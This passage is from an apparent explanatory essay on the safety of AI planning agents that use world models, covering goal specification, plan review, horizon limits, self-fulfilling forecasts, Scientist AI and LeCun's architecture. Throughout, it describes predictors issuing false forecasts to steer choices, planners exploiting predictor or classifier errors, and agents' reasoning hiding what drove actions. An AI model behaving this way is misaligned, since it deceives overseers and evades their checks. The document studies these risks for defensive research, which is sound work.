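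When the agent picks from five complete plans proposed by the model, a plan that the model would write once in a million times becomes at most five times as likely. If the agent instead picks one action at a time from five proposals, this limit compounds at each step, as it does with quantilisation, so after ten steps a plan can become almost ten million times as likely. The cross-entropy method has no such limit, because it keeps moving its distribution towards plans with high scores. Some of Millidge's protection therefore remains when an agent picks from a few complete plans, but little remains when the planner searches freely.

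### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs from the predictor | What a pretrained model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a goal over predicted states | States that record the facts the goal is about | Mostly observations, unless the model writes a program with named variables |
| Changing the goal and keeping the knowledge | Forecasts that don't depend on the goal | Broad knowledge, but forecasts that may shift with the prompt |
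| Reading plans before execution | Readable rollouts that include side effects | Readable text and video, but unreadable features |
| Limiting horizon or search | Scores that contain no long-range planning | Scores and proposals that reflect people's long-range plans |
| Keeping the predictor free of goals | Training that never rewards a forecast for its effects | Pretraining comes close, but post-training often doesn't |

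Writing a goal is difficult because a camera records only appearances. Hubinger and colleagues borrow the example of a camera watching a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the frames look the same as if the diamond were still there, so a reward computed from predicted frames gives both futures the same score. Similarly, a planner told to make people happy could choose a future in which they only look happy on camera. Hubinger and colleagues think that planning directly on such predictions would probably require access to what the model represents about the hidden facts, and getting that access is an unsolved problem. Writing the goal is easier when sensors measure it reliably, as with the position of a robot's gripper, or when a code world model has a variable for it.

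John Wentworth proposes in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* to change the goal that a model's search process pursues. An explicit planner supplies the search process, but the proposal also needs a concept that matches the intended goal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a model's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy. Stating the goal in words doesn't remove this problem, because a language model then has to judge which outcomes fit the words, and the planner may find outcomes that the language model misjudges.

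Another objection is that fast search relies on shortcuts specific to one goal. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its rules for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the target is a useful guide wherever the target is.

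A language model can propose actions for almost any goal, so it suits this method better than Stockfish does. But planners such as RAP use the same network to propose actions and predict their results, and the goal may influence the predictions as well as the proposals. An agent told to obtain a refund might then predict refunds too readily. Engineers can test for this by giving the predictor the same state and action under two goals and comparing its predictions. Dreamer 4's blocked connections keep the goal from influencing its predictions. With a language model, engineers can leave the goal out of the predictor's prompt, though earlier actions may still reveal it.

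### Reading plans and shortening them

Text and video make plans easy to read, but a reader can only judge what the prediction includes. A forecast that deleting a folder will free 40 gigabytes may be correct but omit that the folder holds the only copy of a file. A reviewer should therefore query the model about specific features of the predicted state, such as which files no longer have a copy. Under MPC, the agent plans again after each step, so someone who approves a ten-step plan has in effect approved only the first step.

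*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short planning horizon among the ways to stop an AI system from forming complex, dangerous plans. This works only if the scores at the end of the horizon don't reflect what is likely to happen long after it. In the station example, a planner that looks one step ahead will set out for the bus stop if it has learned that being on the way there is worth 9.5 points. It carries out the two-step plan without ever searching two steps ahead. WebDreamer's "on track" scores have the same effect, because they draw on a language model's knowledge of how whole tasks usually go. A language model may also propose the first step of a long strategy that it has learned from people.

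To impose a real limit, engineers would have to score only what happens within the horizon. The robot-arm tests by Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that this would hurt performance, since planners with short rollouts rejected useful detours.

### Predictors that simulate other agents

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus distinguishes a model such as GPT from the characters it simulates. A model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, even if it has no goals itself, but its ability limits how competent those agents can be. The model will continue a story in which the villain's plan fails as readily as one in which it succeeds, so simulating the villain does not make the model favor the villain's success.

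Messages in a planner's rollouts can sway the model that scores them. Suppose an agent predicts how a supplier would answer an email, and another language model scores the predicted reply. A sales pitch in that reply could influence the scoring model just as a real one might. The planner needs to treat the pitch as evidence of what the supplier would write, not of whether the product is good.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about AI affect how a model expects AI systems to behave. They pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different data. Each version then acted as an AI assistant in 4,174 scenarios and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The extra documents about AI made up about 1% of the training data and described situations similar to some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each version chose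 the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of training on documents about aligned AI carried over to new questions, but the harm from documents about misaligned AI did not. After identical post-training, and when prompted to behave well, the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how a large agent would act. They do show that a model's predictions about AI systems depend on the material about AI in its training data. Those predictions affect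 a planner whose rollouts include other AI systems or its own later actions.

Prompting a model for an extraordinary result can also make it more likely to predict the output of a dangerous author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from people, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose a model assigns a 0.1% probability to a deceptive superintelligence already existing, a one in a million chance to people publishing a full solution to alignment this year, and a one in 100 chance to the superintelligence, if it exists, publishing an apparent solution. Given a prompt stating that a solution has appeared, the probability that the superintelligence wrote it is about 91%. A planner mostly avoids this problem if it predicts what follows from an ordinary action, but not if it generates the plan that led to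 some astonishing success.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Hubinger and colleagues also warn about a predictor that starts to model the effects of its own predictions. In a planning agent, predictions always have an effect because they determine which action the agent takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor can influence this choice by reporting false predictions for some actions.

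Suppose the bus comes on nine mornings in ten, so waiting for it is worth 9 points on average, and walking is worth 8. If the model correctly predicts a 90% chance of the bus coming, the person waits, and the model's average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it predicts only a 70% chance, waiting appears to be worth 7 points, so the person walks. The model predicts the result of walking perfectly, so its error is zero, and nobody checks the false forecast about the bus. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward such false forecasts, because the recorded outcomes don't depend on the model. But engineers could reward them by accident if they tested several models in a working agent and kept the one with the smallest errors. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making predictors compete by scoring each one relative to the others. Steering the person towards an easily predicted action then gives a predictor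 no advantage, because the others benefit as well.

Some forecasts make themselves true. If a travel app announces that a bus won't run, nobody waits for it, and the company may cancel it. If the app announces that the bus will run, people wait and it does. Both forecasts are accurate, so the app can't use accuracy to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the predictor return a set of answers instead of choosing one, so that it can't favour an outcome through its choice.

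Post-training can bias forecasts more directly, as with Qwen-AgentWorld's invented success messages and the loss of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found. The evidence for this is stronger than for self-serving forecasts, which no experiment described here demonstrates in a large pretrained model. A planner should therefore use a predictor fine-tuned on real outcomes rather than assume a popular assistant's forecasts are neutral.

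### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to remove these biases during training. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The researchers argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is intelligent, but it is meant to have no goals and can act only by giving probabilities. In the short term, the team planned to fine-tune an existing model to check other agents' actions. In the longer term, they want to train a new model from scratch so that it doesn't imitate human drives.

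*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design. Before training, a program rewrites most text as a record of who claimed what. If a supplier wrote "this product is safe", the model learns that the supplier made this claim and separately estimates whether it is true. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses that prediction. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a possible use in which an agent proposes a software patch and the predictor forecasts the patch's consequences before anyone installs it.

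The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\,R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper does not measure $R$ or $C$, but argues that both are small because serious harm would require many false reports of safety that fit together, and nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

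That reasoning is weaker when a planner uses the predictor. Even if the predictor's errors are honest and unrelated, the planner can coordinate them by selecting plans whose danger the predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues' case doesn't cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit developing the system, adds that the case doesn't cover larger agents built on the predictor. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its guarantees.

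Consequence-invariance also restricts some of the best ways to correct a world model. Engineers can record the results of the agent's actions and add them to the data for a later training run, but they must not use those results to guide the current run or to choose between versions of the model, because this could reward misleading forecasts like the one about the bus.

Some critics think the line between predictor and agent is too sharp. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter notes that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone carries out its top-rated move. A defender replies that training matters more than use, because a system trained for years to raise a company's share price will almost certainly push the world towards that result, while one trained only on the accuracy of its answers is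 much less likely to. Both points apply to planning agents, where training affects whether the forecasts are biased towards some outcome, but the planner gives the whole system a goal either way.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that never acts can't learn causes from data alone. The refund example supports this claim when the records omit what people knew. But training data can include experiments that other people ran, and a commenter adds that human descriptions of causes are usually right. The essay also predicts that labs that let their systems explore will stay ahead.

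### Trained policies and LeCun's alternative

Most of today's strongest agents don't have the separate parts that these methods assume. They are language models trained further with reinforcement learning, and they reason in text before they act. One network suggests options, predicts their results and chooses among them. Engineers can change the goal by changing the prompt, but the result depends on how the network interprets it. They can read the agent's reasoning, but the text may leave out what led to the action. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't restore the separation, because recovering a world model from an agent's choices gives engineers no way to edit its goals. Shields and limits on the number of actions still work because they operate outside the network.

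Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture in 2022 that keeps the parts separate. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts what each sequence of actions would lead to, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. The cost of a state has two parts:

$$C(s)=C_{\text{fixed}}(s)+C_{\text{learned}}(s)$$

LeCun proposes an agent whose cost function has a fixed part and a learned part. Engineers write the fixed part, which can include safety rules, and training can't change it. The learned part estimates future costs. LeCun argues that such an agent is easier to control than a language model because it can only choose actions that serve its stated objectives.

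V-JEPA 2-AC implements part of this design. It learns from video instead of text, so it has fewer authors to imitate. But to apply a rule such as "don't hurt anyone", engineers would need a classifier that recognises injury in the model's predicted features, and the planner could exploit the classifier's mistakes. LeCun's design also lets the agent train a fast policy on its planner's solutions to handle familiar tasks without searching. Actions from that policy bypass the cost module, so engineers would need to add a separate check.
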